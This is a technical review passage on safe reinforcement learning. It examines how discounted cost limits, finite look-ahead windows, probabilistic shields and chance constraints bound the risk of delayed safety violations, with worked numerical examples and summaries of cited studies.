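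This property can keep a controller from passing its check now and later reaching a state with no safe action. Yang and colleagues show that if a planner requires the discounted cost of its own policy to be 0 in the current state, the states that pass are exactly those from which some policy stays safe forever. This single condition on the current state replaces infinitely many conditions on future states. If the planner uses the cost function of an older, fixed policy, it may reject some states that a better policy could keep safe, but it still accepts no state from which a violation is unavoidable. Their 2023 algorithm alternates between computing the cost function and improving the policy, and they prove that the accepted region grows until it contains every state that can be kept safe.

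A positive limit removes the guarantee. With a limit of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a state passes even if a violation is certain, as long as the violation is at least 299 steps away. Lowering the limit to 0.001 only raises that threshold to 688 steps.

Designers still have reasons to accept a positive limit. The theory of Yang and colleagues covers deterministic systems. In a random system, almost every useful action may carry some risk, so a limit of 0 could forbid nearly all of them. A neural network trained to predict the cost will also rarely output exactly 0, even for a perfectly safe state.

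### The repair example with a discount

In the repair example, the quick repair has a 0.2 probability of failure after *D* steps, so its discounted cost is 0.2γ^*D*. The full repair's discounted cost is 0.

| Delay *D* | Risk within 30 steps | Discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | Discounted cost, γ = 0.999 | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.198 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.181 | 0.2 |
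| 500 | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.121 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.000009 | 0.074 | 0.2 |

At a delay of 100 steps, discounting does better than the 30-step look-ahead. Both discounted estimates are above the limit of 0.05, so the rule correctly forbids the quick repair. At 500 steps, the estimate with γ = 0.99 is less than a hundredth of the true risk, and the agent makes the quick repair. The rule starts to allow the quick repair at a delay of *D* = 138 steps with γ = 0.99 and *D* = 1,386 steps with γ = 0.999.

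More generally, if an action has a probability *p* of causing a violation exactly *D* steps later, a limit *b* forbids it only if

$$D<\frac{\ln(p/b)}{\ln(1/\gamma)} .$$

A discounted limit therefore works like a finite look-ahead whose length depends on the size of the risk. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.05, it forbids a 6% risk up to 18 steps away, a 20% risk up to 137 steps away and a certain violation up to 298 steps away. With γ = 0.999, each of these distances is about ten times as long. Looking further ahead for larger risks makes some sense as a way to divide attention, but the designer has chosen only γ and *b*, and may not realise that they also set these distances.

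Repeated checks help about as much as they do with a finite look-ahead. Suppose the flawed machine fails at step 500, γ is 0.99 and a shield checks the estimate at every step. The estimate grows as the failure approaches and exceeds 0.05 at step 363. A 30-step look-ahead would not detect the failure until step 470. As before, the earlier warning helps only if a mechanic can still remove the flaw.

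When the delay varies, the earliest failures dominate the estimate. If the 0.2 probability of failure is spread evenly over steps 1 to 100, the discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is 0.126, about twice the 30-step estimate of 0.06. The probability and the average delay are not enough to determine the discounted cost. For example, two repairs can each have a 0.2 probability of failure and an average delay of 500 steps. If the first fails, it always does so at step 500, and its discounted cost is 0.0013. If the second fails, it is equally likely to do so at step 1 or step 999, and its discounted cost is 0.099, about 75 times as high.

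Discounting can also rank actions in the wrong order. With γ = 0.99, a 50% chance of a violation at step 500 has a discounted cost of 0.0033, while a 2% chance of an immediate violation has a cost of 0.02. An agent that minimises discounted cost will therefore choose the first action, which is 25 times as likely to cause a violation. With these probabilities and this γ, the ranking is wrong whenever the late violation is delayed by more than 320 steps. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects the ranking at step 500 by raising the late violation's discounted cost to 0.303, but a long enough delay would reverse it again. Because discounting shrinks later violations more, a penalty fixed in advance must be larger when the longest possible delay is longer.

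A distant danger may leave time to act, but the discount is the same whether or not anyone can still prevent the violation.

### From discounted cost to the risk within *T* steps

A limit on discounted cost does put some limit on risk over a fixed period. If the first violation comes at or before step *T*, then γ^*N* is at least γ^*T*. The expected value of γ^*N* is therefore at least γ^*T* times the probability of a violation by step *T*, and dividing by γ^*T* gives

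$$R_T^{\pi}(s,a)\le\frac{C_{\gamma}^{\pi}(s,a)}{\gamma^{T}} .$$

The bound also holds when violations can recur, because further violations only increase the discounted cost.

With γ = 0.99, an action with a discounted cost of 0.05 has a risk of at most 0.055 within 10 steps, 0.137 within 100 steps and 0.373 within 200 steps. From 299 steps onwards, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. That threshold is about three times the effective horizon of 100 steps.

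The bound is exact when every violation happens at step *T*, so tightening it requires some knowledge of when violations happen. For the quick repair with *T* = *D*, for example, the bound is 0.2γ^*D*/γ^*D* = 0.2, which is the true risk.

A designer can instead lower the limit to compensate. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.05 within 500 steps with γ = 0.99, the limit on discounted cost has to be 0.05 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.00033. But then the agent must avoid any action with a 0.1% chance of an immediate violation, although the designer would have tolerated 50 times that risk. With γ = 0.999, the limit would be 0.030, which is much less strict.

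*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of humanoid and flying robots, uses the same inequality to turn a discounted constraint into a guarantee over *T* steps. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(*T*+1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(*T*+1) to a safe one, and requires the expected discounted total to be at most 0. With γ = 1, this keeps the probability of any violation at or below δ. With γ below 1, the probability can exceed δ, but for a fixed *T* the excess vanishes in proportion to 1−γ. To remove the excess altogether, the designer can replace δ/(*T*+1) with

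$$\frac{\delta\,\gamma^{T}(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma^{T+1}} .$$

For δ = 0.05, *T* = 100 and γ = 0.99, the uncorrected constraint guarantees a risk of at most about 0.086, and the correction reduces the allowance per step from 0.00050 to 0.00029. At *T* = 500, the uncorrected bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The corrected constraint is stricter than necessary because it limits the expected number of violations instead of the probability of any violation.

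*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a cost that discourages treatments unlike those in the training records. A limit on this discounted cost can replace a limit on the probability of any violation over *H* steps, but the paper's proof requires γ to be high enough and *H* to be short enough for the chosen risk level.

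Guarantees about a trained policy's discounted cost have the same weakness. Wagener and colleagues use a backup policy that takes over when the agent proposes an action that is too risky compared with the backup's. They prove that the trained agent's discounted cost exceeds the backup's by at most ε, where ε measures how far training fell short of the best policy. If γ is 0.99, ε is 0.01 and the backup never violates the constraint, the guarantee still allows an agent that is certain to violate it at step 459.

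### Stochastic decision horizons

The random clock is usually a way to interpret a formula, but *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method around it. The method adds a simulated survival process, which continues at each step with a probability α that depends on how badly the agent is violating its constraints. The agent receives credit for a reward only if the process has survived so far. The constraint is that the probability of the process surviving until the clock stops must be at least ρ.

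In the recursion for the reward, this amounts to replacing the reward *r* with α*r* and the discount factor γ with γα. A violation therefore reduces the current reward and the weight of all later rewards, but the robot carries on and the simulator doesn't reset.

If α is 0 at any violation and 1 otherwise, the survival probability is 1 minus the expected value of γ^*N*. The constraint then limits the discounted cost of the first violation to 1−ρ, so it tolerates late violations just as much. Milosevic and colleagues prove this with a process that is certain to fail at step *m*. Its survival probability is 1−γ^*m*, which is 0.993 for γ = 0.99 and *m* = 500. They describe the constraint as an average over horizons and say it does not guarantee safety at every step.

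Their formulation simplifies Lagrangian training. For a fixed multiplier η, the combined objective is the original one with η added to the reward at every step, so η acts as a bonus for staying alive. If the reward is 1 minus the effort spent, the 1 already provides such a bonus, and a designer may not need to tune the multiplier.

The method departs from summed costs when α falls gradually with the size of the violation. Milosevic and colleagues mostly use α = exp(−λ*c*), where λ sets how severe the effect is. If *G* is the total cost accumulated by the time the clock stops, a standard constraint limits the average of *G*, which is the discounted cost. The survival probability is the average of exp(−λ*G*), and this exponential hardly changes once *G* is large. To prove that the two measures can disagree, they use an agent that incurs its entire cost on the first step. With λ = 1, a 10% chance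 of a cost of 1,000 gives a survival probability of 0.9 and an expected cost of 100. A slightly higher chance of a cost of 5 gives the same survival probability, and so satisfies the same limits on survival, but its expected cost is only about 0.5.

They also show that a survival process that depends only on the current state and action can't enforce a budget. Suppose the budget is 1, and two routes lead to the same state, one with a cost of 0 and the other with a cost of 1. An action there that costs 1 stays within the budget after the first route but exceeds it after the second. Because α is the same in both cases, it must be wrong in one of them, unless the state also records the remaining budget.

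The two approaches agree if *G* follows an exponential distribution, in which case the survival probability determines the expected cost. Milosevic and colleagues tested how closely this holds for agents trained without constraints on eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. The fit was closest for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, where the actual discounted cost was below the value implied by an exponential distribution by about a quarter for Ant and a sixth for HalfCheetah. It was more than 70% below for CarButton, in which a car has to reach buttons while avoiding hazards. The result for Hopper is unclear because Milosevic and colleagues describe it as a mismatch in their text but a match in their table.

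After a million steps of training, VT-MPO, the more cautious of their two algorithms, kept the cost below the limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks. On CarButton its average cost was 303, no better than the 250 of an agent trained without constraints. The other algorithm, AS-SAC, met the limit on five tasks. With three million steps it also met the limit on CarButton, at a cost of 4, but its reward was negative, so the agent was in effect no longer doing the task. These results agree only loosely with the theory. VT-MPO's cost on Hopper was only 0.2, even though Hopper may count as a mismatch, and Milosevic and colleagues note that a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean training will fail.

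In their main experiment, they trained simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles to walk with little effort, under limits on speed, impact with the ground, joint torque and muscle use. They compared VT-MPO with EWA, an existing method that adjusts the weight on effort during training, with three training runs per method and body. The two methods' best gaits resembled human walking about equally well. On the 90-muscle body, VT-MPO scored 62.9% and EWA 64.6%, but VT-MPO reached its best result after 21 million steps and EWA after 90 million.

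This is good evidence that the method trains efficiently when violations are immediate, but it has little bearing on late violations. The discount factor was 0.99 and each step lasted 0.025 seconds, so the effective horizon was 2.5 seconds. A foot that strikes the ground too hard violates the constraint at once, and the task includes nothing like a flaw that shows up 500 steps later.

### Discounted violation probabilities in predictive control

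Control engineers have used a similar constraint for a different reason. Yan, Goulart and Cannon (2018), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints*, considered a linear system that receives a random push at every step. The controller has to keep a quantity ‖*Cx*ₖ‖, computed from the state *x*ₖ, below a threshold *t*. They required

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\Pr\big(\|Cx_k\|\ge t\big)\le e .$$

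The left-hand side is the discounted cost of a system that can violate its constraint repeatedly.

The pushes may follow a normal distribution, which has no upper bound. A large enough push can then take the system over the threshold whatever the controller does, so no bounded set of states is safe forever and a terminal safe set can't provide its usual guarantee. If the probability of a violation settles at 1% per step, the undiscounted sum is infinite. With γ = 0.9, the same 1% contributes only 0.1 in total, which makes it possible to satisfy the constraint.

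Yan and colleagues' controller plans several steps ahead (seven in their example) and adds a term that bounds the discounted risk of all later steps. They bound each violation probability with Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only the mean and variance of the state. They also replace the fixed limit *e* with a budget εₖ that the controller updates at every step. The controller takes the rest of its previous plan, corrects it for the latest push, and sets the new budget to what the corrected plan requires. At least one plan therefore always fits the budget, however large the push was.

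An unlucky push can increase the budget, so it isn't obvious that the original limit still holds. Yan and colleagues prove that on average

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{k+1}]\le\varepsilon_k-\frac{\|Cx_k\|^2}{t^2}.$$

The last term is the amount charged for the current state, and it is at least 1 whenever the state violates the constraint. Multiplying by γ^*k* and summing over all steps cancels the intermediate budgets, so the discounted total is at most ε₀. If the initial budget is *e*, the controller satisfies the original constraint. A follow-up, *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), proves the same guarantee for a controller that also adjusts how strongly it reacts to deviations.

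Because of the γ on the left, any unspent budget can grow by a factor of 1/γ per step, so the controller can become more permissive over time. In the 2018 paper, Yan and colleagues prove that with the standard choice of feedback, their control law converges to the optimal unconstrained law. They say they deliberately give the far future lower priority.

Their example used γ = 0.9 and a limit of 3.5. In 1,000 simulations of 100 steps each, the discounted sum of violation probabilities was about 0.83. They attribute the large margin to Chebyshev's inequality, which usually overstates the risk. The constraint would even allow a controller that kept the system safe for steps 0 to 9 and then violated the threshold at every later step, because its discounted sum would be 3.49.

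## What a safety limit means under each estimate

Yan and colleagues' limit of 3.5 permits endless violations from step 10 onwards, which an operator would not guess from the number alone. Limits on other estimates are easier to interpret, but they can also permit futures that most readers would expect them to rule out.

### Limits on a fixed window

An operator can easily understand "at most a 1% chance of a violation in the next 100 steps" and check it against records. But this limit doesn't cover step 101. If the agent keeps working, the risks of successive windows add up. Over 100 independent windows with a risk of 1% each, the probability of at least one violation is

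$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63 .$$

If every window starts in a state that satisfies the limit Δ, the agent gets through *k* windows without a violation with probability at least (1−Δ)^*k*. To keep the total risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, the designer would have to set the limit for each 100-step window at about 0.01%.

This calculation assumes that the agent still satisfies the limit when each new window begins, which the shield of Brorholt and colleagues does not ensure. The shield permits an action if the safest behaviour afterwards keeps the risk over the next *h* steps at or below a limit θ. To keep the computation manageable, it ignores any risk the agent has already taken. The agent can therefore reach a state in which no action meets the limit. The shield then permits every action whose risk is within a margin κ of the lowest available, however high that is.

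Even when every action passes, the agent's risk can be far above θ. Suppose θ is 1%, *h* is 100, and at each step the agent can choose a harmless action or one with a 1% chance of an immediate violation. The agent could take only harmless actions after the risky one, so the estimate for the risky action is exactly 1% and the shield permits it at every step. An agent that always takes it has a 63% chance of a violation within 100 steps.

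The probabilities may also be uncertain. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk, estimated from data, lies between 10% and 30%. With a limit of 20%, a shield that uses the worst-case estimate blocks the action, while one that uses the best-case estimate permits it.

### Limits on single decisions

Risk can accumulate in the same way when a shield considers the whole future but judges one decision at a time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) calculated the lowest lifetime risk the agent could still achieve after taking each action. Their shield blocks an action if this risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, exceeds the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. The rule is relative because in some states every action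 is dangerous. In their experiments with Pac-Man and warehouse robots, shielded agents committed fewer violations and learned faster.

Heck and colleagues use a counterexample to show that such a rule does not limit the total risk. An agent passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or one that causes a violation with probability 0.1. In the third, it faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The agent's lifetime risk is 0.1 if it takes neither optional risk, 0.19 if it takes one, and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it takes both.

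Suppose the limit is 0.2. At the first stage, the risky action followed by the safest behaviour gives a risk of 0.19. At the second stage, the calculation starts afresh and gives 0.19 again. Both decisions pass the relative rule with δ = 0.5 and would also pass an absolute limit of 0.2, but the total risk from taking both risky actions exceeds 0.2. With 20 optional risks instead of two, each decision would still pass, but an agent that took them all would have a lifetime risk of 89%.

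Whether the second risk is acceptable depends on whether the agent took the first, so the shield needs memory. Heck and colleagues' *optimistic shield* tracks the extra risk the agent has taken. The limit of 0.2 allows 0.1 above the unavoidable risk, and the first risky action uses 0.09 of that. The second would add 0.081 (0.09 times the 0.9 probability of getting that far), which is more than the remaining 0.01, so the shield blocks it.

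Memory doesn't solve the problem completely. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some policy that already satisfies it. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause a violation. With a limit of 0.5, the agent may take the dangerous action in one of the rooms but not in both. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If it permits the dangerous action in both rooms, an agent that would take it in both has a risk of 1. If it blocks the action in one room, it interferes with an agent that would take it only in that room and so already satisfies the limit.

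The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other room, so it permits both dangerous actions. A *pessimistic shield*, which assumes the most dangerous behavior there instead, enforces the limit by blocking both but leaves the agent little freedom. Heck and colleagues compromise by deciding in advance where the agent may take risks. They go through a log of proposed decisions and permit each one only if the most dangerous policy then allowed would still satisfy the limit. During operation, they permit new decisions only between episodes. If they did so during an episode, the agent could get permission for the dangerous action in whichever room it had entered, and its total risk would again be 1.

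### Different futures with the same discounted cost

A discounted cost of 0.05 with γ = 0.99 is compatible with all of the following futures.

| Future | Risk within 100 steps | Risk within 1,000 steps | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of an immediate violation | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 14% chance of a violation at step 100 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 37% chance of a violation at step 200 | 0 | 37% | 37% |
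| Near-certain violation at step 298 | 0 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.05% chance of a violation at every step, with repeats | 5% | 39% | 100% |

A designer who would accept the first future might well reject the others, but a limit on discounted cost treats them all alike.

In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2022) seek a more meaningful interpretation of such limits, motivated by the case of buildings that share a power network and must keep its voltage within bounds. They multiply the discounted sum by 1−γ so that the steps' weights add up to 1. The result is the probability that the system is in violation at a randomly chosen moment, with early moments more likely to be chosen than late ones. This probability describes only the initial state as γ approaches 0 and the system's long-run behaviour as γ approaches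 1.

The rescaled cost differs from the probability in the random-clock identity, which is the chance that a violation happens before the clock stops. If a crash ends the run and costs 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 1, so with γ = 0.99 the rescaled cost can't exceed 0.01. An agent that is certain to crash on its first step would therefore satisfy a limit of 1%. If the designer also records a cost of 1 for every step after the crash, the rescaled cost of a crash at step *N* is γ^*N*, as in the random-clock identity. The meaning of the limit therefore depends on whether the designer keeps recording costs after a crash.

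Tabas and colleagues also warn against using the constraint function itself as the cost. For a voltage limit, that function might be the voltage minus its maximum, which is negative when the voltage is safe. Safe periods can then offset unsafe ones. With γ = 0.99, a system that stays one unit inside its limit for 100 steps can stay 1.7 units outside it forever afterwards and still have a discounted total below 0. A cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise prevents this.

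The effective horizon is only a rough measure of how far ahead a discounted estimate extends. Tabas and colleagues show that about 63% of the weight falls within the usual horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. For γ = 0.99, that horizon is 100 steps, but it takes 299 steps to include 95% of the weight and 459 to include 99%.

### Turning a rate into a limit

A designer may prefer to limit a rate, such as the share of actions that are dangerous. If the expected cost is ρ at every step, the discounted sum is

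$$\rho+\gamma\rho+\gamma^2\rho+\dots=\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, a cost rate of 10% per step becomes a limit of 10 on the discounted sum of costs. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) used this rate and limit when they trained simulated robots to avoid obstacles.

The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over time. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in a 1,000-step episode, a rate of 10%. If each step has a 10% chance of a violation, the expected discounted cost is about 10, as intended. If the violations fill the first 100 steps, the discounted cost is 63.4, more than six times the limit. If they fill the last 100 steps, it is 0.0075.

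The converted limit can therefore forbid a low violation rate and permit a much higher one. Eleven violations at the start exceed the limit, although the rate is only 1.1%. An agent that behaves safely for the first 230 steps and then violates the constraint at each of the remaining 770 stays within it, with a rate of 77%.

The conversion works much better if the limit applies at every state the agent visits. Let $V_t$ be the expected discounted cost from step *t* onwards. By the recursion, the expected cost at step *t* is the average of $V_t-\gamma V_{t+1}$. Adding these differences over *T* steps gives

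$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[V_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}V_t-\gamma V_T\Big]\le b+(1-\gamma)(T-1)\,b$$

if no $V_t$ exceeds the limit *b*. For *b* = 10, γ = 0.99 and *T* = 1,000, the expected number of violations is at most 109.9, or a rate of 11%. The agent that turns dangerous at step 230 would fail this test, because its discounted cost from that step onwards is close to 100.

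Ma and colleagues' method partly addresses this. It aims to satisfy the limit from every starting state where that is possible, not just on average. A neural network learns a separate multiplier for each state, using states from throughout the agent's experience. They called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe. In their 2021 tests, 3 of 100 episodes were dangerous on one task and 8 of 100 on the other. Three methods that limited only the average had between 47 and 77 dangerous episodes. One of these averaged 9.8% unsafe actions on the second task, within the limit, but 47 of its test episodes were dangerous. Ma and colleagues' agent gave up some reward to be safer, and the tasks did not involve long-delayed harm.

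A designer who can measure the undiscounted rate during training can also adjust the discounted limit until the measured rate is acceptable.

### Translating a probability into a trainable constraint

Designers often want a limit on the probability of a violation, but standard learning algorithms work with sums of costs. Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain (2021), in *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a translation for systems that nobody can reset to a starting state after each trial. They wanted the probability of a violation by step *T* to be at most δ. By the inequality that bounds this probability by the discounted cost divided by γ^*T*, it is enough to keep the discounted cost at or below δγ^*T*. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues reward safe steps instead of penalising unsafe ones, so the constraint becomes

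$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t\ \text{is safe})\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\delta\gamma^{T}.$$

(The threshold printed in the paper is lower, apparently by mistake. For δ = 0.05, *T* = 100 and γ = 0.99, it would permit a discounted violation cost of almost 5, so even an agent that is certain to commit a violation at once could pass.)

With the same numbers, the agent's discounted total must be at least 99.98 out of a possible 100, and a safety critic would have to distinguish these two values reliably. The result also assumes that a much safer policy exists, with a lifetime risk of at most γ^*T*(1−γ)δ, which is about 0.018% for *T* = 100 and 0.0003% for *T* = 500. The assumption is this strict because it allows for a system that stays in violation forever, at a discounted cost of up to 100. If the first violation ended the process, a lifetime risk of 1.8%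 would be low enough for *T* = 100. If every step carries some unavoidable risk, lifetime risk is 1 and no policy meets the assumption.

The discounted constraint in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, with its small allowance for violations at each step, keeps the true risk over an episode at or below δκ, where

$$\kappa=\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}} .$$

The humanoid experiments used γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and episodes of 500 steps. If *T* covers the whole episode, κ is about 30 and the bound on the probability is about 3. For the drone, with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, κ is about 2,300 and the bound is about 115. Both bounds exceed 1, so they guarantee nothing. Restoring the guarantee for the drone would have required cutting the allowance per step from 0.00005 to about 0.00000002.

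They used the discounted constraint because limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning. They suggest that the signal from the direct limit was too sparse, with only one yes-or-no result per episode. Agents trained with the discounted constraint committed fewer violations than agents trained with a standard algorithm and earned similar rewards, and their policies worked on real robots without further training. The researchers acknowledge that the robots were much safer than the theory guarantees and that the experiments did not meet all of its assumptions.

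Their method of estimating the constraint may help explain this. They divided experience into segments of 24 or 32 steps, ignored costs after each segment, and averaged the discounted sums of costs over all the states in the segments. If the segments cover all parts of the episode equally, a violation near the end counts as much as one near the start. The training constraint is then close to an undiscounted limit of δ on the expected number of violations per episode.

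But no segment lasted longer than 0.64 seconds. If an action causes a violation 500 steps later, the violation falls in another segment. It raises the measured cost, but the update does not link it to the action that caused it. This may matter little for falls and collisions. In the repair example, the failures would count toward the measured cost, but the agent would not learn that quick repairs cause them.

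### Probability limits on a discounted sum

*Discounted chance constraints* seem to combine a readable probability with a cost that is easy to handle. In Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, the constraint is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t\le d\Big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

This limit caps the share of runs whose cost exceeds *d*, rather than the average cost over runs as an ordinary limit does. With δ = 0.05, a policy that exceeds *d* in one run out of ten violates the limit, however low its average cost is.

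The sum inside the probability is discounted, but the probability itself is not. Suppose γ is 0.99 and *d* is 0.05. A run with a single violation at step 299 has a discounted sum of 0.0495, so it counts as acceptable. An agent could have such a violation in every run and satisfy the constraint with probability 1. It would also satisfy the constraint if it stayed safe for 757 steps and then had a violation at every later step. Only *d* = 0 makes every violation count regardless of delay, and the constraint then limits lifetime risk to δ.

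To calculate the probability, Lu and Yi track how much of the budget *d* remains. A cost at step *t* uses up γ^*t* times its size, and the run fails once the budget falls below 0. The agent's state has to include the remaining budget and the time, because a violation that fits within the budget late in a run may exceed it early. Lu and Yi round each cost up and the starting budget down, so the result is conservative. They also stop the calculation at a finite horizon and reserve part of the budget for later costs. With γ = 0.99 and the settings in their main theorem, that horizon is at least about 1,400 steps. Because of the reserve, the method can't certify any policy when *d* is 0.

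Looking further ahead also takes more data. Lu and Yi's bound on the number of samples has one term for finding a good policy and one for verifying its safety. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the first term by 1,000 and the second by 10. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

Other authors use similar names for different quantities. Tabas and colleagues use "discounted chance constraint" to mean a limit on the probability of being in violation at a randomly chosen moment. Yan and colleagues limit a discounted sum of violation probabilities. For the agent that turns dangerous at step 757, with γ = 0.99, Tabas and colleagues' quantity is 0.0005 and Yan and colleagues' is 0.05. Lu and Yi's probability of exceeding a budget of 0.05 is 0, and the lifetime risk is 1.

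### Lifetime risk

The limit "at most a 1% chance that this agent ever causes a violation" is the easiest of these to understand, but the risk it limits is the hardest to calculate.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the lowest lifetime risk that any policy can achieve from a state. It satisfies

$$\beta(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\ \min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

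where *P* gives the probability of each next state. Without a discount factor, a pass no longer has to shrink the error, and the true risk is the smallest of what may be several solutions. If the calculation starts from 0 in all safe states, the estimates approach the true risk from below, so stopping early makes the agent look safer than it is.

A machine that fails with probability 0.0001 at each step has a lifetime risk of 1, but its estimated risk is 0.0001 after the first pass and just under 0.0002 after the second. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.0001 would stop after the second pass. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that produce an upper bound within a chosen distance of the true risk.

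Lifetime risk can't distinguish between policies if every step carries a risk of at least *q* > 0, whatever the agent does. The probability of getting through *t* steps is then at most (1−*q*)^*t*, which tends to 0, so every policy has a lifetime risk of 1. A machine with a 1% chance of failure per step has the same lifetime risk as one with a 0.01% chance, although it fails 100 times sooner on average. The discounted estimate is more useful here, because with γ = 0.99 the machines' discounted costs are about 0.50 and 0.0098. Lifetime risk can separate good policies from bad ones if the process ends, as a patient's stay in hospital does, or if the agent can reach a state with no further risk.

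When the number of states is finite and the designer knows the probabilities that matter for safety, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can enforce a limit on lifetime risk both during and after training. Each state carries a *risk level*, which starts at the limit *p*. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns a risk level to every state that might come next. The average of these levels, weighted by how likely each state is, must not exceed the current level. No state may receive a level below the calculated upper bound on its lowest achievable risk, so an unsafe state always has level 1. Since the average level never rises above *p*, the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed *p*.

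This rule prevents the accumulation in Heck and colleagues' three-stage example. With *p* = 0.2, an agent that takes the first optional risk must assign level 1 to the 10% chance of a violation, which leaves a level of at most 0.111 for the remaining 90%. The second optional risk requires a level of 0.19, so the agent can no longer take it. If the agent plays safe at the first stage, it can keep its level of 0.2 and take the second risk.

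In the example with two rooms and a limit of 0.5, the agent has to assign the levels before it knows which room it will enter. It can assign 1 to one room and 0 to the other, or 0.5 to both and take the dangerous action half the time. The method avoids the impossibility result because the agent commits in advance to how it will divide the risk.

In the repair example, the rule with a limit of 0.05 forbids the agent from always choosing the quick repair, whatever the delay *D*. The agent may choose it at random a quarter of the time, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

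### What to report beside a limit

For a finite-horizon limit, the designer should report *H* and how long the agent will operate. A limit of 1% per 100 steps allows much more total risk for an agent that runs for 10,000 steps than for one that stops after 100. The meaning of the limit also depends on whether the estimate assumes that the agent keeps following its own policy or switches to the safest one, and whether the limit applies to each decision or to the whole run.

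The designer should report a discounted limit with both γ and the length of a step. The humanoid and the drone both used γ = 0.99, but the humanoid made 50 decisions per second and the drone made 100, so the weight of a violation halves for about every 1.4 seconds of delay for the humanoid and every 0.7 seconds for the drone.

The reader also needs the distribution of delays between an action and the violation it causes. Suppose a repair has a discounted cost of 0.05 with γ = 0.99 and daily steps, and records show that all failures happen between day 50 and day 200. The probability of failure is then between 8% and 37%. If the records cover only the first 200 days, the designer should report that too, because they would not include a failure on day 500. Similarly, if 300 independent test runs of 1,000 steps contain no violation, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk within 1,000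 steps is below 1%, but the tests provide no direct evidence about later steps.

The designer should report whether violations can repeat and how the cost is recorded after the first violation. The range of 8% to 37% assumes that a machine fails at most once. If it can fail up to three times in the same period, the probability of any failure could be as low as 2.8%, because several failures in one machine can produce the same discounted cost as single failures in several machines.

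## Experiments that vary the length of the look-ahead

Every finite look-ahead misses violations that come late enough. To find out how far ahead a particular robot should look, researchers run the same agent with several values of *H* and keep everything else fixed. Thomas and colleagues, for instance, tried 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better. In the more detailed comparisons, safety or performance improves as *H* increases over the first few steps, then tends to level off or get worse. The reasons and remedies differ between studies.

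### A four-legged robot with four horizons

A walking robot often falls some time after the mistake that caused the fall, such as a scuffed foot or a poor recovery step. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a safety critic to predict falls in a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. They labelled each state in recorded runs unsafe if a fall followed within the next *H* steps, and safe otherwise. The critic learned to predict these labels.

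Distant falls count for less in this training. A safe example has a weight of 1, while an unsafe example whose fall is *n* steps away has a weight of 0.95^*n*. That is 0.60 for a fall 10 steps away, 0.28 at 25 steps and 0.08 at 50. Ju and colleagues use these weights because the label becomes less reliable with distance. If a sudden shove knocks over a robot that was walking well, the states before the shove are also labelled "unsafe", although nothing was wrong with them.

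The weighting makes the critic a mixture of the two kinds of estimate. Suppose a state leads to a fall exactly *n* steps later with probability *p*, and otherwise to no fall within the window. The prediction that minimises the weighted error is

$$\hat p=\frac{0.95^{n}\,p}{0.95^{n}\,p+1-p}.$$

For *p* = 0.2, this is 0.13 at 10 steps, 0.065 at 25 and 0.019 at 50. Beyond *H* it drops to 0. Unlike an ordinary discount, the weighting keeps the value at 1 for a fall that is certain to happen within the window.

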